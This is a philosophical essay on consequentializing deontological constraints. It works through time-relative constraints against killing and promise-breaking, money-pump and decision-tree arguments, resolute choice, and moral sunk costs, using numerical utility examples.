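Consequentializers can answer Mark Schroeder's complaint about "good relative to Ana" by talking instead about what Ana ought to prefer. Emet doubts that this helps. He accepts that parents have a special reason to prefer that their own children flourish, because being a parent involves special concern for a child's well-being. But constraints don't require special concern for the victim's well-being. Suppose you foresee that Jane will break both her legs if she goes on a trip. It still seems wrong to break one of her legs against her will to keep her at home, even though she would be better off. So any reason to prefer not to break her leg must be of a different kind.

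Portmore can answer that the reason is respect for Jane, but Emet's other worry is harder to meet. Constraints seemed paradoxical because they require us to bring about worse outcomes. Consequentializing was supposed to remove the paradox by showing that constraints serve something we already recognize as good. If the reasons for Ana's preference depend on how good the outcomes are, Emet's argument about self-centredness applies to them. If they don't, the preference may be perfectly reasonable, but the constraint still requires Ana to bring about a worse outcome. That won't trouble Portmore, who thinks we should sometimes prefer worse outcomes, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to base constraints on a familiar idea of goodness.

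### Production and response

Some critics grant that the verdicts match but question whether the project makes sense on its own terms. In *The Perils of Earnest Consequentializing*, Tenenbaum (2014) accepts for the sake of argument Portmore's claim that any remotely plausible moral view has the same verdicts as some consequentialist view. But people like Portmore, whom Tenenbaum calls earnest consequentializers, also need to preserve the appeal of consequentialism.

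Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that the appeal of consequentialism doesn't survive the rewriting. That appeal is the idea that producing the best outcome can't be wrong. He thinks this idea is compelling only if acting is nothing more than aiming to produce an outcome. If some acts, such as keeping a promise or respecting a right, are also responses to a situation, then a promise or a right can be a reason against producing the best outcome.

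Muñoz compares action with belief. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, it might be best if you believed it, but the money is the wrong kind of reason, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts. Few people feel compelled to say that we may believe whatever would have the best results. If actions aren't only about results either, we should feel no more compelled to say the same about what we may do.

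He then argues that consequentializers can't accept that acting is only producing effects. Imagine a villain who can make people disappear by willing it. In one case, five people will disappear unless he makes a sixth disappear, so he does. In another, all six are about to disappear, and he can save either the five or the sixth, so he saves the five. The effects are the same in both cases, since one person is gone and five remain. If acts differ only in what they aim to produce, he has done the same thing twice. Yet a consequentializer wants to say that killing the sixth person is worse than letting him disappear.

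She might answer that only the killing produces an outcome that includes a killing. But this assumes that the two acts already differ, which is what she has to explain. She might also point out that the sixth person was already in danger in only one of the cases. Muñoz replies that this is a fact about the past, so if it matters, it matters as something to respond to. She has then accepted the kind of reason deontologists believe in.

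A consequentializer could borrow the distinction between killing and letting die from common sense, and say that agents may aim at one and not the other. She could then keep her ranking and the claim that every act has an end. But she could no longer argue from the nature of action that rights and promises are the wrong kind of reason, so she would need another argument for preferring the counterpart theory to the original.

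### What bystanders should hope for

Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, argues against constraints themselves. He claims that if a constraint matters, we should generally want people to respect it, so we should prefer five killings to one killing that prevents the five. But he argues that this preference is inconsistent with thinking it very important whether an attempt to prevent the killings succeeds.

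We can see the conflict in Ana's case by adding an outcome in which she kills Ben and the attackers kill the five anyway. The table compares Ana's utilities with those of a bystander whose formula counts only deaths.

| | Ana refrains, the five die | Ana kills Ben, the five survive | Ana kills Ben, the five die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | −950 | −1,000 |
| A bystander | 0 | 40 | −10 |

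If the bystander ought to share Ana's ranking, then whether she kills Ben should matter twenty times as much to him as whether doing so saves the five. This is hard to accept, since Ana and the attackers are all strangers to him, and the five would be murdered too. Suppose he instead thinks every killing equally serious. Then the outcome is one killing worse if Ana kills Ben and fails to save the five than if she spares him, and four killings better if she kills him and saves them. So he should hope that Ana kills Ben.

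Setiya and Dougherty, who want everyone to oppose such killings, therefore have to say that a killing done to prevent other killings is much worse than an ordinary one. A theory with agent-relative rankings can accept that the bystander should hope Ana kills Ben, but Chappell would say that the constraint then doesn't really matter. Emet could disagree, since he thinks Ben has a claim on what Ana does, not on what anyone hopes. It would still be awkward for the bystander to tell Ben, "You have a right not to be killed, and I hope Ana violates it."

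### Using the numbers without the reasons

Most of these objections don't affect someone who, like Lazar, uses utilities only to handle risk. Lazar can agree that the ranking is a gimmick, that it reverses the order of explanation, and that "good relative to Ana" is just a label. Muñoz's argument doesn't affect him either, because he isn't trying to preserve the appeal of consequentialism. Chappell's argument does affect him, but only because, if it succeeds, there is no constraint for him to represent.

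*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives some reasons to worry even about this limited use. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a deontologist would rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or to be morally neutral. S. Andrew Schroeder replies that some Kantians judge an act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. The maxim settles whether the act fulfils the obligation, so on their view there is no probability to assign. A formula that requires one would make them answer a question that doesn't arise on their theory.

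A single ranking can also hide distinctions. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, and this is wrong even though it has a better result than any permissible option. The counterpart theory has to rank the act below all of those options, perhaps next to giving slightly too little to charity. That ranking is enough if we only want to know which acts are permissible. But the two acts may call for different reactions, and we can't tell this from their ranks.

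Schroeder's most practical example comes from health economics. Cost-effectiveness analysis can take account of how fairly a policy distributes health, but its simplest version just adds up the benefits. Christopher Murray, writing about how to construct a standard measure of lost years of healthy life, would adjust the measure for ethical values only if there was a consensus on them. He found much evidence that people care about distribution, but he left it out of the measure because they disagreed about how it matters. Schroeder thinks that analyses like this have probably made health policy less sensitive to distribution than most of the people involved would want. Nothing in the mathematics requires this, but the simple version became the default, and people used the results without noticing what was missing.

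He considers Lazar's project more promising because it aims only to extend deontological theories to uncertain cases, though he still has concerns about it. If we know from a theory's verdicts that Ana's options tie at a 5% risk to Ben, we can work out what she should do at 3%, provided the theory satisfies the axioms of expected utility. We don't need to know why killing Ben is wrong, because only the probabilities of the outcomes have changed.

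When the outcomes have new features, we do need to know whether the constraint is about what people do to others or about what they turn out to have done. One formula might penalize deaths the agent has caused, and another only killings through the agent's future actions. These can give the same verdict on every risk to Ben, but they give different verdicts on who should get the antidote, so we need to know what the constraint is about to choose between them.

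The verdicts we started with also don't settle another of Portmore's cases. Lupe said at a party that she would vote for a certain candidate, but there is no fact of the matter about whether she was too drunk to make a promise. He thinks she should want it to be definitely true that she has broken no promise, and should weigh this against the benefits of electing someone better. Even if we knew exactly how bad it is to break a clear promise, we couldn't work out how much weight to give this one without asking why promises matter.

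## Violating a constraint now to prevent one's own later violations

The reason behind a constraint also matters when all the killings at stake are the agent's own. Suppose Ana planted a bomb last week that will kill five people on Tuesday. She regrets it, but on Monday she finds that she can stop the bomb only by killing Ben. If she spares him, she will have killed five people instead of one. Our formula starts at 50 and subtracts 10 for every death and another 990 for every person Ana kills, so killing Ben has a utility of −950 and sparing him −4,950. The formula was meant to represent a constraint against killing, yet here it requires her to kill an innocent person.

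Some deontologists think she must refuse. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, reports that Frances Kamm and Richard Brook hold that you must not violate a constraint against one person even if you will otherwise violate it against several others later. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, observes that the standard defence of constraints doesn't settle the matter. On that defence, constraints give each of us a reason not to kill rather than a reason to minimize killings overall. This explains why Ana may not kill Ben to prevent killings by other people, but it leaves open whether she may kill him to prevent killings she would otherwise commit herself.

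### Predicting one's own wrongdoing

The bomb will go off whatever Ana decides to do on Tuesday. Suppose instead that there is no bomb, but she knows that on Tuesday she will freely choose to shoot five people unless she kills Ben on Monday. She could kill nobody on either day, and plainly ought to, but she won't.

Ana is in the same position as Frank Jackson's man who could raise both arms but won't. If we count everything she could do over the two days as an option, the conflict disappears, because killing nobody is best. If we take her behaviour on Tuesday as given, she has to choose between killing Ben and murdering five people the next day. But preventing those murders is a poor excuse for killing Ben, because she could have decided not to commit them.

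Hammerton's main example avoids this complication. Sylvia has made equally important promises to César, Asha and Beth. Her promise to César falls due now, and the other two fall due next week. Because of an unforeseen problem, she can keep either her promise to César or the other two. Resolving to behave better next week would not change this.

### Four rules about promises

Hammerton describes four rules that someone who accepts a constraint against breaking promises might have in mind. All four forbid Sylvia to break a promise just to stop other people from breaking theirs. They have different implications when she has to break at least one promise herself, as the table shows.

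| Rule | All three promises fall due now | César's falls due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Every option is wrong | Every option is wrong |
| Never break a promise when you can keep them all | No verdict | No verdict |
| Break as few promises as you can | Break the promise to César | Break the promise to César |
| At each moment, break as few promises as you can at that moment | Break the promise to César | Keep the promise to César |

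Hammerton thinks each rule is a problem for deontologists. A flat ban doesn't imply that it is better for Sylvia to break one promise than all three, and neither does a ban that lapses when she can't keep them all. The two minimizing rules do imply this, but he argues that anyone who accepts them has become an agent-relative consequentialist. Adding a minimizing rule that overrides the flat ban makes the ban redundant, because the minimizing rule gives all the same verdicts on its own.

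Someone who only wants to calculate with utilities has less of a problem, since a minimizing rule is already an instruction to maximize something. But she still has to choose between the two minimizing rules, and only the rule about the present moment agrees with Kamm and Brook. Hammerton calls this rule moment-relative, and we call it time-relative because it gives Sylvia one aim today and another next week.

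Taken alone, this rule doesn't take future violations into account, so it would give Sylvia no reason to make a phone call today that would ensure she keeps next week's promise. To fix this, Hammerton adds the rule about breaking as few promises as possible overall, but applies it only when no present violation is at stake.

Always giving priority to avoiding present killings works when outcomes are certain, but under risk it has the same defect as the ordered lists we considered for absolutists. Suppose Ana could stop her bomb by driving to the police station on Monday. Driving carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian now, so if present killings always come first, she has to stay at home and let the bomb kill five people. Finite numbers avoid this problem. Suppose each killing has a disvalue of 1, or 10 if Ana commits it now. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian then has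 an expected disvalue of 0.00001, while stopping the bomb prevents a disvalue of 5.

We also have to say when a killing takes place. Hammerton imagines Carlo, an anarchist who loses his desire to kill while he is throwing a grenade into a crowd. He can no longer hold on to it, but by flicking his wrist he can send it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will kill two. In a delayed version, the grenade would jam if it went right and kill the two a few minutes later. If a killing takes place when the victim dies, killing the one has a disvalue of 10 and killing the two has a disvalue of only 2, so Carlo ought to kill two people. If it takes place when the killer acts, the disvalues are 10 and 20, and he ought to kill one. Hammerton treats the delayed version as parallel to Sylvia's promises, but it is hard to believe that a delay makes killing two people better than killing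 one. A time-relative constraint should therefore treat a killing as taking place when the killer acts. Ana planted her bomb last week, so on Monday those five killings still have a total disvalue of 5, while killing Ben has a disvalue of 10.

### The agent's record and the victim's status

Whether Ana may minimize her own killings depends largely on why we think killing is wrong. Hammerton notes that philosophers who base constraints on the agent's integrity or clean hands often accept minimizing, and he cites David McNaughton and Piers Rawling as an example. If Ana should refuse to kill because of the kind of person killing would make her, it is hard to see why she should prefer to become the killer of five. Johnson calls this view "mere agent-relativity" and rejects it in favour of a constraint that is both agent-relative and time-relative.

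Philosophers who explain constraints by appeal to the victim usually reject minimizing one's own violations. On Nozick's theory, as Portmore explains in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, constraints limit what we may do in pursuit of any end. Minimizing the number of people you kill is one such end, so it can't justify killing Ben any more than getting rich could. This view draws on Kant's idea that people have a dignity that we can't trade for anything, including more dignity.

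Portmore prefers to give agents ends, and his approach handles the bomb well. In his antidote case, he thought you should save Yasmin's two victims rather than your own, because you had already wronged yours and couldn't change that. Ana has likewise already done wrong by planting the bomb. If only killings through her future acts carry the extra 990, sparing Ben has a utility of 0 and killing him −950, the same as when strangers were going to kill the five. But this doesn't help with murders she has yet to commit, or with Sylvia's promises, because an agent whose end is to commit as few violations as possible from now on would still do better to commit one than five.

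Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, develops Kamm's view that people are inviolable. He compares a person's status to a solid wall. A wall that I can't walk through is no more important for that reason than the walls that stop other people. Ana may not kill Ben because of his status, but that status doesn't make him more important than the five. She has no permissible way to save them, and this seems equally true whether a stranger or Ana herself would kill them.

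In *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, Steuwer argues instead that the relation between an agent and the people she might wrong explains why we may not minimize our own violations. An obvious worry is that Ana stands in the same relation to Ben as to the five she would kill on Tuesday. A defender can answer that she owes it to each of them not to kill them when the occasion arises. She owes this to Ben on Monday and will owe it to the five on Tuesday, when she will wrong them if she shoots them. This is a natural way to think about respect, but it comes very close to giving her a different aim each day.

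Experiments on moral judgement haven't focused on this kind of case. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, surveys studies in which people judge whether someone may sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway train. In a study with thousands of participants, 85% thought it permissible to divert the train towards one person, but only 12% thought it permissible to push someone off a bridge to stop it. In both cases the train would kill the five, so neither result shows what people think when the agent would kill them. May suggests that many of the factors influencing such judgements reflect how involved the agent is in bringing about the harm. Ana would be fully involved whether she killed Ben or the five, so if nothing else influenced people's judgements, they might well tell her to kill Ben.

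### A ranking that reverses

To see what a time-relative constraint costs, suppose that on Sunday Ana already knows she will either kill Ben on Monday or kill five people on Tuesday. Let K be the total number of people she kills in a world w, and let Kₜ be the number she kills by what she does on day t. Her utility on day t is

Uₜ(w) = −K(w) − 9Kₜ(w)

so a killing costs 10 on the day she commits it and 1 when she looks at it from any other day.

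| | Ana kills Ben on Monday | Ana kills five people on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Utility on Sunday | −1 | −5 |
| Utility on Monday | −10 | −5 |

On Sunday she prefers to kill Ben, and on Monday she prefers to spare him, though she has learned nothing new and neither outcome has changed. No single utility function can represent both rankings, because it would have to assign the outcome in which she kills Ben both a higher and a lower number than the outcome in which she spares him.

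We can still represent her by a function of a world, an agent and a time. On any given day, her preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory, which are about preferences at one time. But we can no longer use Sunday's utilities to predict or justify what she does on Monday.

Ana's ranking on Sunday can matter even though she doesn't have to decide anything until Monday, because sometimes an earlier, innocent choice settles the matter. Suppose that on Sunday Sylvia has to buy a train ticket. One ticket would take her to César on Monday but get her back too late for Asha and Beth, and the other would let her keep her promises to those two. If promises get the same numbers as before, then on Sunday breaking the promise to César counts 1 against an option and breaking the other two counts 2, so she buys the ticket that lets her keep two promises. On Monday, breaking the promise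 to César counts 10 and breaking the others still counts 2, so she wants to exchange her ticket. If she sees this coming on Sunday, she will prefer a ticket that she can't exchange. She might also pay for the exchange on Monday, which raises the question of whether someone could exploit her by offering her trades.

A time-relative constraint doesn't have to produce reversals. Economists who study impatience have long known that preferences stay consistent if every day of delay reduces the weight of an event by the same proportion. If a killing counts for a tenth as much with each day's delay, then on Monday, killing Ben that day has a weight of 1 and killing the five on Tuesday has a total weight of 0.5. On Sunday the weights are 0.1 and 0.05, so Ana's ranking stays the same. But this way of keeping her ranking consistent has a serious drawback. A killing a week away counts for only a ten-millionth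 as much as a killing today, so Ana would hardly bother to take precautions against it.

We could also try to avoid reversals by ignoring time and assigning a higher disutility to killings that Ana commits to prevent other killings. Killing Ben then has a disutility of 10 on both days, and killing the five has a disutility of 5. But this fails for the same reason as a similar proposal we considered when looking for a constraint that everyone could share. Suppose Ana will commit two preventive killings on Tuesday unless she commits one on Monday. Refraining on Monday then has a disutility of 20 and killing has a disutility of 10, so she ought to kill. The time-relative formula assigns 2 to refraining and 10 to killing, so it still forbids the Monday killing.

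### An argument from consistency over time

Someone who thinks that Ana should minimize her own killings could turn the reversal into an argument:

1. On Sunday, Ana ought to prefer killing one person on Monday to killing five on Tuesday.
2. If she learns nothing new and the outcomes stay the same, what she ought to prefer also stays the same.
3. On Monday, she ought to bring about whichever of the two outcomes she then ought to prefer.
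4. So on Monday she ought to kill Ben.

The first premise is most plausible when the killings are unrelated. Suppose Ana will use one gun on Monday to kill one person and another on Tuesday to kill five, and on Sunday she has time to lock away only one of the guns. She should obviously lock away Tuesday's. But a deontologist can say that the situation is different when she would have to kill Ben to spare the others. Ben already has a claim on her on Sunday, so perhaps she should prefer even then not to kill him. This makes her preferences consistent, but it treats preventive killings as especially bad, and as we have just seen, Ana may then have to commit one preventive killing to avoid committing two.

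A defender of time-relative value will reject the second premise. We have accepted that Ana and a bystander can rank the same outcomes differently without either being mistaken, and Derek Parfit argued that anyone who allows reasons to differ between people has to explain why they can't differ between times. One possible explanation is that Ana has to carry out on Monday the plans she made on Sunday, while the bystander doesn't have to carry them out at all. If her aims change every day, she can't count on completing anything that takes longer than a day. Pointing out that she learns on Monday that the time has come doesn't help much, because she knew on Sunday that it would come and exactly what she would be choosing between.

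The remaining option is to reject the third premise. Emet thinks that what we ought to do can differ from what we ought to favour. On such a view, Ana might prefer the outcome with fewer killings all along and still be forbidden to bring it about. Her preferences never change, so we can't accuse her of inconsistency. This is probably the most natural reply for a traditional deontologist, but it gives up representing constraints by what agents ought to prefer. It also doesn't settle what Sylvia should do on Sunday. Buying either ticket breaks no promise, so nothing forbids her to buy the one that lets her keep two promises, and on Monday she will be required to exchange it if she can.

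Decisions over time also cause trouble for deontologists who relax constraints when this is in everyone's interest. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, uses cases with several decisions to argue that we can't combine constraints with acting in everyone's interest, and concludes that we should give up the constraints. To see how the two could conflict, suppose six people are hidden in identical suitcases, five on a railway track and one on a bridge above it, and each person is equally likely to be in any of them. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge will stop a train that would otherwise kill the five. This lowers everyone's chance of dying from five in six to one in six, so on Sunday all six would want Ana to plan to push it.

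On Monday she opens the suitcase on the bridge and finds Ben. Pushing him is now clearly against his interest, and the constraint forbids it. Unlike in our earlier cases, she has learned something. But she would have changed her mind whoever was inside, so she knew on Sunday that she would abandon her plan if she looked. She therefore has a reason not to look, even though looking has no other drawback and would let her find out whom she was about to kill. A deontologist can avoid this by forbidding the push from the start, but must then reject a plan that all six people would choose for themselves.

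### When the later killings are only probable

People rarely know that they will violate a constraint in the future. Suppose that if Ana spares Ben on Monday, there is a probability q that she will kill N people on Tuesday, and that killing him would remove this risk. Sparing him has an expected disvalue of Nq whether she evaluates it on Sunday or on Monday. Killing him has a disvalue of 1 when evaluated on Sunday and 10 when evaluated on Monday. If Nq is between 1 and 10, she therefore ranks killing him above sparing him on Sunday and reverses that ranking on Monday.

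| People she might kill on Tuesday | On Sunday, she prefers to kill Ben if the risk is above | On Monday, she prefers to kill Ben if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | No risk is high enough |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |

A deontologist who thinks that Ana may never kill Ben, however many people she would otherwise kill later, could cap the total disvalue of later killings at just under 10. This cap has the same drawbacks as the cap on the value of saving lives.

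Stopping herself may also involve only a risk to Ben. If the act that would save the five has a probability p of killing him, its expected disvalue is p on Sunday and 10p on Monday. When q is 30%, sparing Ben has an expected disvalue of 1.5, so on Monday she may act only if p is at most 15%. On Sunday she would accept any risk to him, including certain death. The question of whether she is consistent therefore arises only for risks above 15%, where her rankings on the two days differ.

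Under risk, someone may also change her mind just because she has learned something new. Suppose Ana counts every killing as 1, whenever she commits it. On Sunday she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will kill five people on Tuesday. She plans to kill Ben to prevent this, since killing him counts as 1 and sparing him as an expected 1.5. By Monday she has found help and the chance has fallen to 10%. Sparing Ben now counts as an expected 0.5, so she spares him. She looks just like someone with a time-relative constraint, and we can tell the difference only if we know what she has learned.

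In practice, killing Ben would rarely remove the risk completely, so we should count only how much it reduces the risk. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that she will kill the five if she spares Ben, and 75% sure that she will kill them if she kills him. Killing Ben then lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, which prevents an expected 0.75 killings on Tuesday but adds a certain one on Monday. She ought to spare him even if she only wants to kill as few people as possible.

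<!-- Editor: I left out "A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations". The research tool said not to look for that paper elsewhere, and the library record supplied came from doing so. The consistency argument above is a general one, not a reconstruction of that paper. The Lopez et al. (2009) experiments are also missing, because the pages gave no design or results. -->

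## Money pumps and outcomes that include the path taken

On Sunday, Ana would rather kill Ben on Monday than kill five people on Tuesday, but on Monday she would rather spare him. Someone who knew this could sell her an arrangement on Sunday and its opposite on Monday. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent when she makes them but together leave her worse off by her own standards.

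Philosophers first used money pumps against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from the 1950s in which a dean offers you a full professorship at $5,000 a year. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. You pay the dean $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, you have your original contract back and have lost $60.

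If you knew the dean's whole scheme, you would stop after the first exchange, because the second would only lead to the third. But Gustafsson describes another scheme that works even on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to let you keep the full professorship for $20 and end the meeting. If you refuse, he will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate professorship, and if you refuse that too, for the assistant professorship. You would accept the last offer, so your choice at the second stage is between the associate and assistant posts, and you would take the associate one. Your choice at the first stage is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship less $20, so you pay. Yet you could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer.

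Gustafsson argues that whether your preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet. He doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. What you lose needn't be money, as long as losing it makes the outcome worse in some way you care about. For a moral theory, the loss has to matter morally, so we can suppose that whatever Ana pays would otherwise have gone to an ambulance service.

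### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond has a similar argument that doesn't involve traders. It uses decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events with a consequence at the end of each path. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, showed that a few conditions on choices in such trees lead to expected utility theory. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, applies the result to moral theories and assumes that:

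- The theory gives verdicts for every logically possible finite tree.
- Its verdict at any point depends only on the part of the tree that is still ahead.
- If two trees make the same consequences available with the same probabilities, the theory permits the same ones in both, however the choices are arranged.

These conditions rule out cycles. Suppose a theory requires A over B, B over C, and C over A. In a single choice among all three, it must permit at least one, say A. In a second decision tree, the agent first either takes B or moves on to a choice between A and C. At that later choice the theory requires C, so she can't permissibly end up with A. But both trees offer the same three consequences, so the theory should permit A in both. The same problem arises if the theory permits B or C in the single choice.

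Hammond proves that the three conditions also imply Independence, and that a theory meeting them must maximize expected utility if its verdicts don't change abruptly when probabilities change slightly.

Hammond's argument judges acts only by their consequences, but he counts everything morally relevant that happens along a path as part of the consequences, and he accepts that this can include who did what. He also allows for past resolutions, provided that we record whether the agent kept them. Amartya Sen thought that a gap could remain between evaluating consequences and making a deontological assessment, however broadly we understood consequences. Hammond replies that we can close any such gap by adding more to the consequences. He admits that this makes his consequentialism a tautology, and would rather argue about what belongs in the consequences. Ana can therefore refuse to kill Ben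 without violating any of Hammond's conditions, even if killing Ben would lead to a better future for everyone else.

The more we add to the description of a consequence, though, the less Hammond's argument can rule out. The proof against cycles moved A from the end of a one-step path to the end of a two-step path. If A's description includes the number of steps, that move is impossible. If every consequence includes the entire path to it, no two different trees can have the same consequences, and the third condition no longer restricts anything. So the argument works only if the same consequence can be reached by more than one path.

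### Fifty dollars, earned or stolen

Nadia prefers $50 to $20 and $20 to nothing, but she would rather have nothing than steal $50. If we record only the money, her preferences look cyclic, because she also seems to prefer nothing to $50.

A trader who believed this might try to exploit her. For a small fee he gives her $20, and for another fee he swaps the $20 for $50. To complete the cycle, he now needs her to give up the $50 for nothing. She refuses because she got the $50 honestly. If he had offered her a stolen $50 instead, she would have kept her $20.

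| Outcome | Nadia's utility |
|---|---|
| $50, honestly gained | 50 |
| $20, honestly gained | 20 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| $50, gained by theft | −100 |

The trader could cheat by handing her a stolen $50 and telling her only afterwards that it was stolen. She would then give up the money and be poorer by the amount of his fees. But as Gustafsson says, losing to someone who knows more than you do needn't mean you are irrational. A money pump shows that something is wrong with your preferences only if you know from the start what offers you will get.

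Gustafsson also points out that a money pump has to be possible, and some outcomes can't occur in the order it requires. The trader needs a single outcome that Nadia would accept in place of $20 and then give up for nothing, but there isn't one.

Whether Nadia stole the money is a fact about the past, and a stolen $50 note may be as useful to her from now on as an honest one. Still, including the theft in the outcome doesn't make her preferences immune to criticism. If she refused to steal $50 when the alternative was nothing, but stole it when the alternative was an honest $20, she would be inconsistent. There is also no reason to treat the money-only description as the original and hers as a revision. Schwarz makes this point about decision theory in general, since people often care about more than the goods they end up with.

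### A contract to kill and a release from it

Ana's preferences are harder to defend. As before, a killing counts 10 against an option on the day she commits it and 1 on any other day. If nobody interferes, she will spare Ben on Monday and kill five people on Tuesday. On Sunday, a trader offers to sell her, for 0.1, a contract that makes her forfeit something worth 6 if she spares Ben. Under the contract, 11 would count against sparing him on Monday and only 10 against killing him, so she would kill him. But on Monday the trader offers to tear up the contract for another 0.1.

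| | No contract, Ana spares Ben | Contract, Ana kills Ben | Contract and release, Ana spares Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on Sunday | −5 | −1.1 | −5.2 |
| Utility on Monday | −5 | −10.1 | −5.2 |

If she considers only the current offer, she buys the contract on Sunday and the release on Monday. She then kills the five on Tuesday, as she would have without the trader, and is 0.2 worse off. On both days, she ranks this below refusing the contract.

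Looking ahead would prevent this loss. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates this with an example of Hammond's. Someone would like to try an addictive drug and stop before it harms him, but he knows that once he has started he won't want to stop. He becomes an addict if he takes each decision as it comes, but never starts if he looks ahead. Similarly, if Ana knows on Sunday that she will buy the release, she sees that signing the contract leads to −5.2 and refusing it leads to −5, so she refuses.

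But the trader can also exploit her foresight, much as the dean did. Suppose Ana has already signed the contract, and the trader will offer to release her on Monday for 0.1. On Sunday he offers to stay away, also for 0.1. If he comes, she will buy the release, which is worth −5.1 on Sunday's ranking. If she pays him to stay away, she will kill Ben, which is worth −1.1, so she pays him. Yet refusing both offers would have been better by 0.1 on either day's ranking, because she would have killed Ben without paying anything.

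It isn't obvious that this makes her irrational. Gustafsson's pumps assume that the agent's preferences stay the same. He contrasts them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people with different preferences each choose sensibly and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Brian Hedden has used this comparison to argue that someone can be exploitable without being irrational. Gustafsson answers that a person whose preferences never change should be able to cooperate with herself. But Ana's preferences do change, so that answer doesn't apply to her. A defender of time-relative constraints can say that she wastes the 0.1 because her aims differ from one day to the next, not because she reasons badly on either day. That seems fair to Ana, but it is an uncomfortable thing to say about a moral theory, since the theory gives her the conflicting aims.

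### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different response, called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would later prefer not to. The would-be addict tries the drug and then stops. The professor resolves to refuse all the dean's offers and keeps his job without paying anything.

For Ana, being resolute means deciding on Sunday to kill Ben and then doing it. She doesn't need the contract and won't buy a release, so the trader gets nothing. But she has killed Ben on a day when her theory forbids it. The constraint was supposed to stop her from killing him even to prevent her own later killings, and a resolution made the day before seems a poor reason to violate it.

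Gustafsson has more general objections, which depend on what being resolute involves:

- If the agent acts against her strongest preference, she is irrational, because her preferences already take account of everything she cares about.
- If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she abandons the ones she was trying to defend.
- If making the plan leaves her unable to do anything else, she no longer faces the original decision.
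- If she values sticking to plans, we have to include this in the outcomes and ask whether it is reasonable. Gustafsson thinks the mere fact that she adopted a plan gives her no reason to follow it.

A deontologist may think that people sometimes ought to do what they don't prefer, and so reject the first objection. I find the last objection persuasive about private resolutions, but not about promises. If Ana promised Ben on Sunday that she would spare him, he has a claim on Monday that she keep her word, so the outcome in which she kills him should include a broken promise.

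### Risks that are already past

Theories that violate Independence, such as the one that adds a fixed penalty for exposing Ben to a risk above 1%, can also lead to money pumps. In our earlier example, Ana saves all five safely if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she can either save two safely or save all five at a 2% risk to Ben.

Before the toss, the plan to save all five is worth 40 and the plan to save two after tails is worth 35, but after tails she prefers to save two. She can foresee this, so before the toss she would pay 1 to commit herself to saving all five, which leaves her with 39 instead of 35. She could have carried out that plan without paying. Gustafsson uses a pump of this form to defend Independence.

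*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) argued that such agents needn't change their minds. On Machina's view, a risk you have already taken still counts even if the bad outcome never occurred. After tails, Ana should therefore treat her two options as parts of the gamble she originally faced. They are still worth 40 and 35, so she saves all five as planned and has no reason to pay for a commitment.

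This makes her violate Hammond's second condition. After tails she accepts a 2% risk to Ben, though she would refuse the same risk if nobody had tossed a coin. Whether that is defensible depends on why endangering Ben wrongs him. If it wrongs him because of the danger he is in when she acts, the toss makes no difference, since the danger is the same either way. If it wrongs him because the whole procedure might treat him unfairly, his chance of escaping through the toss may be relevant.

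Machina's best-known example is the mother who won't toss the coin again once it has decided which child gets the treat. Gustafsson accepts that she is rational, but denies that her case shows possibilities that are no longer open matter in general. He includes the fairness of the toss in the outcome, so he can explain her choice by what actually happened, without Machina's rule.

### Can the loss be part of the outcome?

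Someone with cyclic preferences could try the same strategy. She might insist that "the full professorship less $20" is a different outcome from "the full professorship less $20, when I could have kept it for nothing". If she dislikes the second enough, she won't pay the dean.

Like Broome, Gustafsson thinks we have to limit such distinctions. He counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. This is close to Broome's principle of individuation, but it also counts outcomes as different when they are too unlike to compare, even if preferring either one would be irrational.

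Gustafsson then argues that it is irrational to mind, for its own sake, that you have paid for something you could have had for nothing. The lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and you should consider only what you can still get. Even when the dean makes his first offer, you know you won't end up keeping the job for nothing, because you would accept one of his later offers. But it is still irrational to pay when you could keep it for nothing. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may care about goes beyond a purely formal decision theory.

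He treats Maurice's holidays the same way. Maurice may care about whether staying at home is cowardly, but not about which trip he turned down in itself. We can then imagine a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. If his preferences are still cyclic under these descriptions, a trader can exploit him.

### Deaths already caused

Some sunk costs differ from the dean's $20. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar returns to the problem of Anton's coin, this time with a runaway trolley that will kill five people. If you pull a lever, the trolley may stop harmlessly, or it may kill one person on a side track and loop back towards the five, with another person now on the side track. Suppose saving the five is worth at most one death, and your first attempt has killed someone. May you try again?

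Lazar rejects the two simple answers introduced in Anton's case. The Quota View sets a limit in advance, so after one death you couldn't save the five even if the only risk was a small chance of someone losing a finger. On the Prospective View, past deaths don't count, so if the first attempt was permissible, every later one is too.

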